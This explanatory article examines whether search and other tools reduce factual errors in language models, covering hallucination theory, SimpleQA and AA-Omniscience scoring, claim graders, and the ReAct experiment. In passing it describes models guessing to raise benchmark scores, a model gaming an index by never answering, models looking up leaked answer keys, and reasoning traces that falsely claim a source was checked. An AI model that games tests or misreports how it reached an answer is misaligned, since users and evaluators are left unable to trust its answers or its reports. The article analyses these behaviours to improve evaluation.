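# Whether tool use and action selection reduce factual errors in language model outputs

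## How a tool call can prevent or cause a factual error

A large language model generates text a fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing during training. If a user asks who directed a film, the model can answer from what its parameters retained from training, which researchers call closed-book answering. Developers have also connected models to outside software such as search engines, web browsers, calculators and programs that run code. A connected model can send this software a request, known as a tool call, and base its answer on the result.

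Language models make factual errors, or false statements about the world, both when they answer from memory (closed-book) and when they use tools. Many of these errors are called hallucinations, which in the broadest use of the term are statements presented as fact without support, though studies define and count them differently. Tool calls prevent some of the errors that models make from memory but cause new ones, for instance when a search returns a wrong page. How much tool calls help depends first on why closed-book answers go wrong.

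### Why answers from memory are false

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this stage leads to errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half random falsehoods, and separate the two. Any language model can do the sorting: label a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, because

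error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text at that threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is also small, and the sorting error is the main term.

Spelling follows patterns, so correct and incorrect spellings are easy to sort, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. For facts without a pattern, the bound is simpler, and the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The proof covers only pretrained models, and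 later training can teach a model to decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives a simple counterexample to the idea that all systems must hallucinate: a question-and-answer database with a calculator, which returns "I don't know" for any question it can't answer.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested how much a paper's rarity affects whether models can name who wrote it. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and used citation counts as a proxy for how often each paper appears in training text. Their error rate is the share of all names, true and generated combined, that the model either invented or left out. For papers with at most two citations, it exceeded 98% on every model. For the most-cited papers, it fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1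 and to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, so an assistant that can decline might invent fewer names.

When GPT-4o only had to pick the right author list out of four, it scored 79%, after correction for chance, even on the papers with at most two citations. The score dropped when the wrong options included a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance. A model can thus fail to produce a fact that it could pick out from a list. A search result might therefore help just by supplying the right candidate, though Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

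Other facts, such as who holds an office or a sports record, were right in the training text but have changed since. The model's parameters don't change after training stops, so they can't reflect later updates. Answer keys also go out of date, so a model with current information can be marked wrong for a correct answer. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment that interleaved reasoning with Wikipedia searches, found outdated answers in one of its question sets.

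Scoring makes things worse. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and declining is worth zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect with results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
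|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, despite making nearly three times as many errors as the model below it. Kalai and colleagues argue that because developers choose and tune models by such scores, they favor models that guess. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because under ordinary scoring a model that finds nothing still has a better expected score if it guesses than if it admits it doesn't know.

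### What a tool call is

Before the model starts, the developer adds a description of each tool, including the format for requests, to the context, which is the text the model reads to produce its next words. To use a tool, the model writes a request in that format, such as a search command followed by a query. Outside software detects the request, runs the search and adds the returned text, called the observation, to the context. The model then writes another request or an answer. The search gives the model more text to read but doesn't change its parameters, and the added text may be false.

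Between requests, a model may also write thoughts, which are passages of reasoning that have no effect outside its own context. A trajectory is the whole sequence of thoughts, actions and observations up to the answer, and the reasoning trace is the thoughts alone. If a model uses no tool, the trace is its written chain of thought. Action selection is the choice at each step between calling a tool, reasoning further and answering.

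A model may write that it needs to search without actually searching. In an example from *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a small model asked about the film *The Great Silence* wrote that it needed to search for the director, but it issued no search request and then wrote that it remembered the director as Sergio Leone. After training on example trajectories, the same model issued a search request, and the result contained the correct name, Sergio Corbucci.

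In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none of the three searched the web. All three gave titles that sound like machine learning dissertations but are wrong. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, which is the right university. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007, respectively.

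Suppose the same question goes to a model that has a search tool. The model writes a thought that it is unsure of the title, then a request with the query "Adam Kalai PhD thesis". The software runs the query and returns the opening of the thesis, Kalai (2001), *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, with the date May 16, 2001 and the Carnegie Mellon report number CMU-CS-01-132. The model writes a second thought, that this is the title page, and copies the title from it instead of guessing.

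A search can also introduce an error. Microsoft's website has a catalog entry with the same report number, year and abstract as the thesis, but it gives the title as *Better Computers for Better People* (Kalai, 2001). A model that reads only this entry will give the wrong title and can cite a respectable page for it. The correct title is the one on the thesis's title page, which Kalai and colleagues use when they cite the thesis.

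### Truth, support and faithfulness

The catalog entry shows why we need to distinguish whether an answer is true from whether the source consulted supports it. A third property is whether the written reasoning, or trace, is faithful, meaning that it reports how the model reached the answer. An unfaithful trace can still read well. The invented cases below all concern the dissertation, and in each only one of the three properties holds.

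| Title given | What happened | True | Supported by the cited page | Faithful trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* | The title came from memory. The model cites the catalog entry and writes that it found the title there. | Yes | No | No |
| *Better Computers for Better People* | The title came from the catalog entry. The model writes that it checked the title page, which it never opened. | No | Yes | No |
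| *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* | The search returned nothing. The model writes that it is guessing, and it is. | No | No | Yes |

An error is harder to catch when the user's message already contains the correct title and the model repeats it, but cites the title page and claims to have taken the title from there. A reader who checks will find that the answer is correct and that the page supports it. Only the model's account of how it got the title is false, and testing whether such an account is faithful requires experiments on the model itself, such as altering its reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

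Studies define hallucination differently. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) specifies what is true (the reference world), what part of it the model can see (the view), and which source takes precedence when sources disagree (the conflict policy). It counts a claim as a hallucination if the claim is false of the reference world. Under this definition, the title *Better Computers for Better People* is a hallucination if the conflict policy ranks the title page above the catalog. A study that counts only statements unsupported by the retrieved text would not count it as one. Readers therefore need to know a study's definition to interpret its hallucination figures.

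Information can go stale within a trajectory as well as in a model's memory. Liu and colleagues also built questions from long records of commands typed at a computer terminal, in which the model can see both an old value and a newer one. Of their 529 terminal questions, 187 test whether the model relies on the outdated value instead of the one in the latest output.

### Errors prevented and errors introduced

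Search can help most on questions a model cannot answer from memory. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports a test on 200 questions that a model with 7 billion parameters had missed in all five closed-book attempts. Without tools, the model gave confident wrong answers to 62% of them. When it could choose whether to search, the rate was 41%. The rate was 24% for a version trained to search with credit assigned to whole trajectories, and 9% for one trained with credit assigned to separate segments of them. The sample favors search because the model rarely had a correct answer in memory that search results could corrupt. The measure also doesn't separate correct answers from refusals, so part of the drop may come from models declining to answer more often.

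Searching can make a model's answer less accurate when the model already remembers the subject well. In a preliminary experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated numerical quantities with and without web search. Search made the estimates worse overall, giving the better estimate in only 39.8% of comparisons. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. For GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in that setting, it fell from 5.5 to 2.6, though with so few questions the improvement could be chance. The experiment used only 25 questions per dataset and set the models to low reasoning effort, and a less accurate estimate is a milder failure than a wrong name. Still, the pattern is consistent with search mostly helping models that lack the knowledge.

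*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures of this kind. In one, the model's memory held the correct value of an identifier, but the search returned a different value, and a second program used the wrong one to compute the final result. In another type, every query about an obscure historical fact fails and the system returns an empty answer, which asserts nothing false but deprives the user of a correct answer the model alone might have given from memory.

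*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested eleven models on scientific questions about images. Ten had web search and a code interpreter, and one had only search. All eleven were more accurate with tools, but the net gain doesn't show how many errors the tools introduced. Across the models, tool use corrected 708 wrong answers and made 250 right answers wrong, which is more than one new error for every three corrections.

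### An accounting of errors

A short formula keeps these effects apart. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the model calls a tool, and *g* the share of those calls that return usable evidence. Let *e*₀ be the error rate on questions answered without a call, *e*₁ the error rate after a good result and *e*₂ the error rate after a bad one. The overall error rate is

*E* = (1 − *c*)·*e*₀ + *c*·[*g*·*e*₁ + (1 − *g*)·*e*₂].

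This example uses *c* = 0.8, *g* = 0.75, *e*₀ = 0.10, *e*₁ = 0.05 and *e*₂ = 0.50. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| Path to the answer | Share of questions | Error rate | Contribution to *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool call | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Call, good result | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Call, bad result | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All questions | 1.00 | | 0.15 |

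Search returns bad results for a fifth of the questions, and these questions produce two thirds of the errors. If the model never erred after a good result, *E* would fall only to 0.12. Improving search so that *g* is 0.9 would lower *E* to about 0.10. If the model declined to answer after every bad result, *e*₂ would be zero and *E* would be 0.05, but a fifth of the questions would go unanswered. Because *E* counts only false answers, it has to be considered together with the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

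To tell whether tools reduced errors, we need the error rate the model would have had from memory on the same questions it searched for. Comparing *E* (15% in this example) with *e*₀ (10%) doesn't show this, because a model that selects its actions sensibly answers the easy questions from memory and searches on the hard ones, so *e*₀ describes only the easy questions. After a call, the average error rate here is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 0.16. Calling a tool therefore reduces errors if memory would have been wrong on more than about 16% of the searched questions, and adds errors if it would have been wrong on fewer. A search is clearly worthwhile for finding out who wrote a rarely cited paper, but it can only add errors when the question is the capital of France.

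Actual errors are not always easy to classify this way. *Search, Do not Guess* breaks down 66 errors by small search models. Poor or insufficient retrieval played a part in 23, and in 33 the model relied on a false memory or distrusted what it had retrieved. Sixteen errors fall in both groups because the search returned too little and the model filled the gap with something false. Within the second group, disbelieving a good page belongs under *e*₁, and a false memory used without any search belongs under *e*₀.

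## How factual errors are counted

The error rate *E* in the formula above is the share of all questions to which a model gives a false answer. Many published "hallucination rates" use a different denominator, or count claims, citations or reasoning steps instead of answers. These differences can reverse the ranking of two models and make a search tool look more or less useful than it is.

### Short questions with one answer

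Each question in SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has one answer that should not change over time. A grading model compares each response with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the safety testing of the GPT-5 models, includes closed-book SimpleQA results for seven models. Here are the results for two of those models, with four measures calculated from the same answers.

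| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 22% |
| Wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Declined (the remainder) | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong answers per question asked | 40% | 26% |
| Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | 89% | 33% |
| Wrong answers per question attempted | 42% | 54% |
| Right minus wrong | +15 | −4 |

OpenAI divides errors by all questions and reports hallucination rates of 40% for the larger model and 26% for the smaller one. Dividing instead by the questions each model got wrong or declined to answer gives 40/(40 + 5), or about 89%, and 26/(26 + 52), or about 33%. The smaller model has the lower rate by both measures, mainly because it declines so often. When it does answer, it is wrong more often than right, unlike the larger model.

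Wrong answers as a share of all questions measure how often an assistant will mislead its user. Wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly measure how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. OpenAI's older o3 model was right on 54% of the questions and wrong on 46%, so it almost never declined, and its rate by the second measure is about 100%.

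Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark built around this second behavior. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Their software wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, and filtered out ambiguous ones. The tested model has no tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then sorts the answers into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested decimal place, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* as the numbers in these four groups,

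hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A heavier penalty raises that threshold and can also change rankings. In the SimpleQA example, gpt-5-thinking leads at a penalty of one point, but gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 2.4 points. The appropriate penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, so it differs between a pub quiz and a drug dosage.

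A model can also exploit the index by never answering. It would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test, and its hallucination rate would be 0%. In that test, however, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Short questions are simple to grade, but each tests a single fact, and search makes many of them easy. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-5-thinking reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, while an estimated 3% of the benchmark's items are faulty. Faulty items could therefore account for more than half of the remaining errors, which leaves little room to measure whether one search system is better than another.

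### The closed-book baseline in late 2026

In the original AA-Omniscience test of November 2025, only three models scored above zero on the index, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leading scores in early November 2026 were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The current version is harder for most models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for the change of questions to explain.

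Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The index score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have been wrong on about 22% of all questions. That is about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and an index score of 54, which implies that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also made more than four times as many errors. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was outside the top three on the index, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

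Results on the older questions also show how much scores depend on a model's willingness to guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, against 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the index did not change. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

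A study that compares last year's model answering from memory with this year's model using search would wrongly attribute to search any reduction in errors that the newer model achieved without a tool, by learning when to decline to answer.

### Long answers split into claims

Most real answers contain many claims, some true and some false, so evaluators usually split a response into separate claims and check each one. For example, "Kalai received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2001" contains one claim about the university and another about the year. The claim-level error rate is the number of false claims divided by the number checked.

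Researchers commonly use two sets of prompts to count factual errors. FActScore, from 2023, contains requests for biographies of notable people. LongFact, from 2024, contains questions written by a language model that require detailed answers about specific things, such as people or places, or about broad concepts. LongFact came with an automatic grader, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). As Fan and colleagues describe it, SAFE first extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the snippets that Google returns and writes another query based on them. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

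OpenAI used a different grader for the same prompts. Its o3 model lists the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, check them with a browsing tool and mark each as true, false or unsure. If a response has 80 true claims, 5 false and 15 unsure, its error rate is 5% if the unsure claims are included in the total and 5.9% if they are excluded. A grader that only checks whether the evidence supports a claim, as SAFE does, might count all 20 false and unsure claims as errors.

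Even when few claims are false, many responses can contain an error. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, about 45% of responses with 30 claims would contain at least one false claim. OpenAI measured errors both per claim and per response on prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled for all models. The share of claims with a minor or major error was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% smaller.

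None of these measures counts omissions as errors. A biography can have an error rate of zero even if it leaves out its subject's best-known work or consists of only three sentences, each unlikely to be wrong.

### Whether a citation supports its statement

When a model cites sources, a grader can check the citation as well as the claim. Fan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of citation failure. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the model has misidentified it. In a content-grounding failure, the source exists but does not support the statement attached to it. Their example of the second kind is a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, with a citation to the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real and the citation details are correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so a grader would have to read the paper to notice the error.

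The grader extracts claims together with their citations and searches for evidence in up to five rounds. It opens the cited pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words, and judges the reference and the content separately. A claim counts as a hallucination if either fails. The hallucination rate is the share of hallucinated claims among those the grader could extract and verify.

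Both checks test whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The wrong thesis title therefore passes both when it cites Microsoft's catalog entry, while a true statement with a badly chosen citation fails. Claims are extracted only if they come with a reference, so a model could also lower its error rate by leaving doubtful statements uncited.

### Steps checked against the evidence so far

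A model can invent something on the way to a correct answer. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) propose TRACE, a method that examines the whole trajectory. It records the tool called, the input and the observation from each step in an evidence bank. A grading model gives a step a 1 if its thought contains information or assumptions that the evidence from earlier steps cannot support, and a 0 otherwise. The average is the trajectory's hallucination score, so one unsupported thought in four steps gives 0.25.

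Measuring the share of unsupported thoughts can reveal differences between agents (models working with tools) that the accuracy of their final answers does not. On a set of tasks involving images and tools, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B all had an overall accuracy of 52% to 53%. But the share of unsupported thoughts, averaged over four graders, was under 1% for o3-mini, about 2% for GPT-4.1 and about 5% for Qwen-72B.

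TRACE counts a thought as a hallucination if no tool has returned the information in it, even when the information is correct. For example, the thought "Kalai studied at Carnegie Mellon, so I'll search there" is true and useful, but before the first search, nothing in the evidence bank supports it. Kim and colleagues chose this rule to test whether agents select and use the right tools. The rule makes the score a poor measure of factual error, particularly for models that can recall many facts without tools. A model can also score well by stopping when it cannot proceed, which is why Mistral-7B had almost no unsupported thoughts despite an overall accuracy under 2%.

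### How well graders agree with people

Nearly all of these numbers come from a language model's verdicts, so their accuracy depends on how accurately that model grades. To check the grader it used on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people had. It took this as a reason to trust the grader.

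The explanation is plausible, since checking claims is slow and tired readers miss errors. But it rests on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed cases, and the card does not give the number decided in the grader's favor. The 75% agreement rate is also hard to interpret by itself. If people had marked a tenth of the claims false, a grader that approved everything would have agreed with them 90% of the time. Nor could the exercise detect false claims that the grader had failed to extract. A comparison of two models can still be valid if the grader's mistakes affect both equally, but the absolute error rates are less certain.

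Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students annotate just over 120 claims in ten responses to research questions, which took about ten hours. They then compared three automatic graders with the students' consensus.

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
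| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

It is easier to check whether a source exists than whether it supports a statement. On the harder task, all three graders fell short of the agreement between the students. The best grader and SAFE differed by about seven claims, all from one subject area, so a larger test could rank the three graders differently.

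Kim and colleagues validated TRACE by inserting flaws into correct trajectories and testing whether graders found them. Five grading models correctly labeled 94% to 96% of steps as hallucinated or not with the evidence bank, and 89% to 95% without it. Inserted flaws are probably easier to spot than natural ones, because the graders agreed much less on real trajectories. On the same trajectories from the agent Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Sonnet 4 marked about 32% of steps as hallucinated and Llama-3.3-70B marked about 5%.

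Llama-3.3-70B was lenient toward most of the agents, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the strictest of the four graders, even toward its own trajectories. These differences in strictness explain most of the gap that looks like a Llama model favoring a related model, so hallucination rates from two different graders aren't comparable.

A stored reference answer gives the grader less discretion. Jackson and colleagues picked a Gemini model to grade AA-Omniscience because it matched human grading better than three alternatives. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the Gemini grader then in use with GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing strong agreement with human judgment. It also changed the graders of two other benchmarks, and most models moved by less than a point on its overall index. That index averages many benchmarks, so the shift on AA-Omniscience alone may have been larger.

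### What can distort a comparison with and without tools

A model's error rate can fall when search is turned on because the model has better evidence or because it declines more questions. For example, a model answering from memory might get 50 of 100 questions right, get 40 wrong and decline 10. On the same questions with search, it might get 50 right, get 20 wrong and decline 30. Its errors have halved, but it gets no more questions right. Fewer false answers may still be useful, but instructing the model to decline when unsure might have achieved the same reduction without search.

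Search gives a model more material, so it may make more claims in a long answer. The number of false claims can then rise even as the error rate falls. For example, 20 claims with a 10% error rate include two false ones, while 60 claims with a 5% error rate include three. The opposite happens if search makes the model cautious and brief. Vagueness also lowers the error rate, since "Kalai finished his doctorate in the early 2000s" is harder to get wrong than a specific year. On AA-Omniscience, answers that are accurate but too imprecise count as partially correct, not as hallucinations.

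Many benchmarks are online together with their answers, so a model with a search tool may also look up the answer key instead of the fact. Artificial Analysis keeps part of its question set private. When it launched the current version in October 2026, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. If models with search later do much better on the public questions, leaked answers would be a likely explanation. Reading the trajectories is a more direct check. In one of its coding benchmarks, Artificial Analysis scores attempts as zero if a scanner flags them for looking up the solution.

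The grader's own search can make the benefit of search look smaller or larger than it is. SAFE reads only snippets, so it can reject a true claim whose support is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues expect this to be worst for niche and technical statements. A model with search would find such details by opening a full page, so a snippet-based grader may underrate the benefit of search. A grader that reads full pages but uses the same search engine as the tested model makes search look better than it is, because it is more likely to catch the closed-book model's errors than the ones that came from the search engine. Both can find Microsoft's catalog entry, for example, and the grader will then confirm the wrong title.

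A related problem can arise when the grader and the model being graded share training. When OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on long answers, it used o3 as the grader. If o3 made the same factual error when grading as when writing, and did not correct it by browsing, it would mark its own errors as correct, and the comparison would understate gpt-5-thinking's advantage. Artificial Analysis uses a single grader for AA-Omniscience, but for a different benchmark, in which models judge professional work, it uses a panel of three judges from different developers to reduce bias toward any one model family.

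Tests that require citations put the closed-book model at a further disadvantage because it has to recall each source's author, title and address from memory. It can get these wrong even when the fact is right. In such cases, turning search on would reduce reference failures without making the statements more accurate. Results should therefore include separate figures for the two kinds of citation failure and for the truth of the claims.

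### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The two conditions should differ only in access to the tool. The same model version should answer the same questions in both, with the same reasoning effort and the same instructions about length, citations and declining to answer. The same grader should score both sets of answers without knowing which came from search. It should read full sources and check the answers against something other than the tested model's own search results. Links can reveal which answers used search, so evaluators should remove them before grading unless they are testing citations. They should also block the benchmark's own pages or check whether those pages appear in the trajectories. For facts that change, the answer key has to be correct on the day of the test.

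The results should include the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so readers can compute any of the rates above. For long answers, they should include both the number of true claims and the share of false ones. It also helps to pair the answers by question, as *Science Edge Evaluation* did, and to count answers that changed from wrong to right separately from those that changed from right to wrong.

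## The ReAct experiment: reasoning interleaved with Wikipedia searches

ReAct (short for "reason" and "act"), a prompting method that Yao and colleagues introduced in October 2022, is an important source of the claim that language models hallucinate less when they can act. The model alternates between writing out thoughts and searching Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts that allowed only thoughts, only searches or neither, using the same model and questions each time. With ReAct, the model invented far fewer facts, but on one of the two question sets it did not give more correct answers.

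### WebGPT and Toolformer

The idea that looking things up reduces hallucination is older than ReAct. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search Bing, follow links, quote passages and write an answer from them. They used human demonstrations and people's choices between pairs of answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's without browsing, although the extra training may explain part of the gain. Nakano and colleagues suspected that browsing also reduced hallucinations, citing earlier work on retrieval in conversation, but they did not test this directly because the people checking the answers struggled to spot subtle hallucinations.

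In *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model with 6.7 billion parameters created its own training examples by inserting tool calls into ordinary text. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. On the question set Natural Questions, the trained model scored 12.6% with calls disabled and 17.7% with calls enabled, nearly all of them Wikipedia searches. On TriviaQA, the gain was smaller, from 46.7% to 48.8%. The model could make only one call per question, so it could not rephrase a failed query, whereas ReAct allows several attempts.

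### How ReAct works

At each step, an agent chooses an action from a set *A*, based on a context *c* that contains everything so far. Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*,

where *L* is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. A thought is an action from *L* that brings back no observation but becomes part of the context for the next step.

The set *A* contained three actions:

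- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name or, if no such page exists, five similar page names.
- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" command in a browser.
- finish[answer] ends the task with an answer.

Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they did not train it further but put worked examples in the prompt, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. For each FEVER claim, the model has to say whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or has too little information. They gave the model only the question or claim to work from, so it had to recall or find the relevant facts.

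The researchers wrote the ReAct examples by hand, then deleted parts of them to make the other prompts. They removed the actions and observations to leave a chain of thought from memory, and removed the thoughts to leave a series of searches, a condition they call Act. The standard prompt kept only the question and answer.

### A worked example

One of the hand-written examples is a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The table paraphrases the trajectory Yao and colleagues wrote for it.

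| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation. | search[Colorado orogeny] | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| 2 | The eastern sector isn't mentioned. | lookup[eastern sector] | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains. | search[High Plains] | The name refers to one of two regions. |
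| 4 | Search for the one in the United States. | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| 5 | This gives the answer. | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The thoughts in steps 2 and 4 show the model how to continue when a result lacks the needed fact. The chain-of-thought version of the same example states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and gives the elevation, with no source for either fact. It shows the model how to answer from memory, whether or not the model knows the facts.

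The format is still in use. *TIMA* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, includes a trajectory of the same kind.

### Accuracy on the two question sets

The HotpotQA score is exact match, the percentage of the model's answers that match the stored answer's wording. The FEVER score is the percentage of claims for which the model chooses the correct label out of three.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
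|---|---|---|
| Standard (answer only) | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act (searches only) | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct (thoughts and searches) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues explain that true and false claims in FEVER can differ by a small detail, which makes precise, current information valuable. For example, one false claim dates the American film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. The model accepted this claim with chain of thought but rejected it with ReAct after finding the date 2007. With Act, it ran the same search but still accepted the claim, so retrieving the page was not enough.

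FEVER accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally. For example, the model was given the false claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program. With chain of thought, it answered that the claim was supported, which would mislead a user. With ReAct, it answered that there was not enough information, which also counts as wrong but would not mislead anyone.

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 2 points below chain of thought and 1.3 below the standard prompt. These gaps are small enough to depend on the choice of questions. *ReAct Prompting*, the project's code page, reports that PaLM-540B with ReAct scored 29.4 on 500 random HotpotQA questions and 62.2 on 500 random FEVER questions. A HotpotQA score from 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The page has no chain-of-thought score for the same sample, so we can't tell from it which method was better. Still, search clearly did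 not produce a large gain on HotpotQA.

### Why the wrong answers were wrong

Yao and colleagues sampled 200 HotpotQA trajectories and labeled them by hand. For both ReAct and chain of thought, they took 50 trajectories with right answers and 50 with wrong answers. Hallucination accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's.

These percentages describe right and wrong answers separately, so multiplying each by the share of answers it covers gives an estimate for 100 typical questions. For ReAct, 6% of the 27.4 right answers is about 2 hallucinated trajectories, and the wrong answers add none. For chain of thought, 14% of the 29.4 right answers plus 56% of the 70.6 wrong answers is about 44 hallucinated trajectories.

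| Label | ReAct, sample | Chain of thought, sample | ReAct, per 100 questions | Chain of thought, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked right, sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% | 26 | 25 |
| Marked right, hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% | 2 | 4 |
| Marked wrong, hallucination | 0% | 56% | 0 | 40 |
| Marked wrong, reasoning error | 47% | 16% | 34 | 11 |
| Marked wrong, failed search | 23% | n/a | 17 | n/a |
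| Marked wrong, but only the wording differed | 29% | 28% | 21 | 20 |

ReAct did not improve accuracy, because other failures replaced the hallucinations. Per 100 questions, it had about 40 fewer failures from hallucination, but about 23 more from reasoning errors and 17 more from unsuccessful searches. Excluding answers that differed from the stored answer only in wording, both methods failed on about 51 of every 100 questions.

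Yao and colleagues attribute the extra reasoning errors to ReAct's rigid format, which limits how the model can reason. The model often got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions, possibly because the software always chose the most probable next word. In another case, the question listed nine *Hairspray* cast members and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The model started looking up the nine one by one instead of searching for the show.

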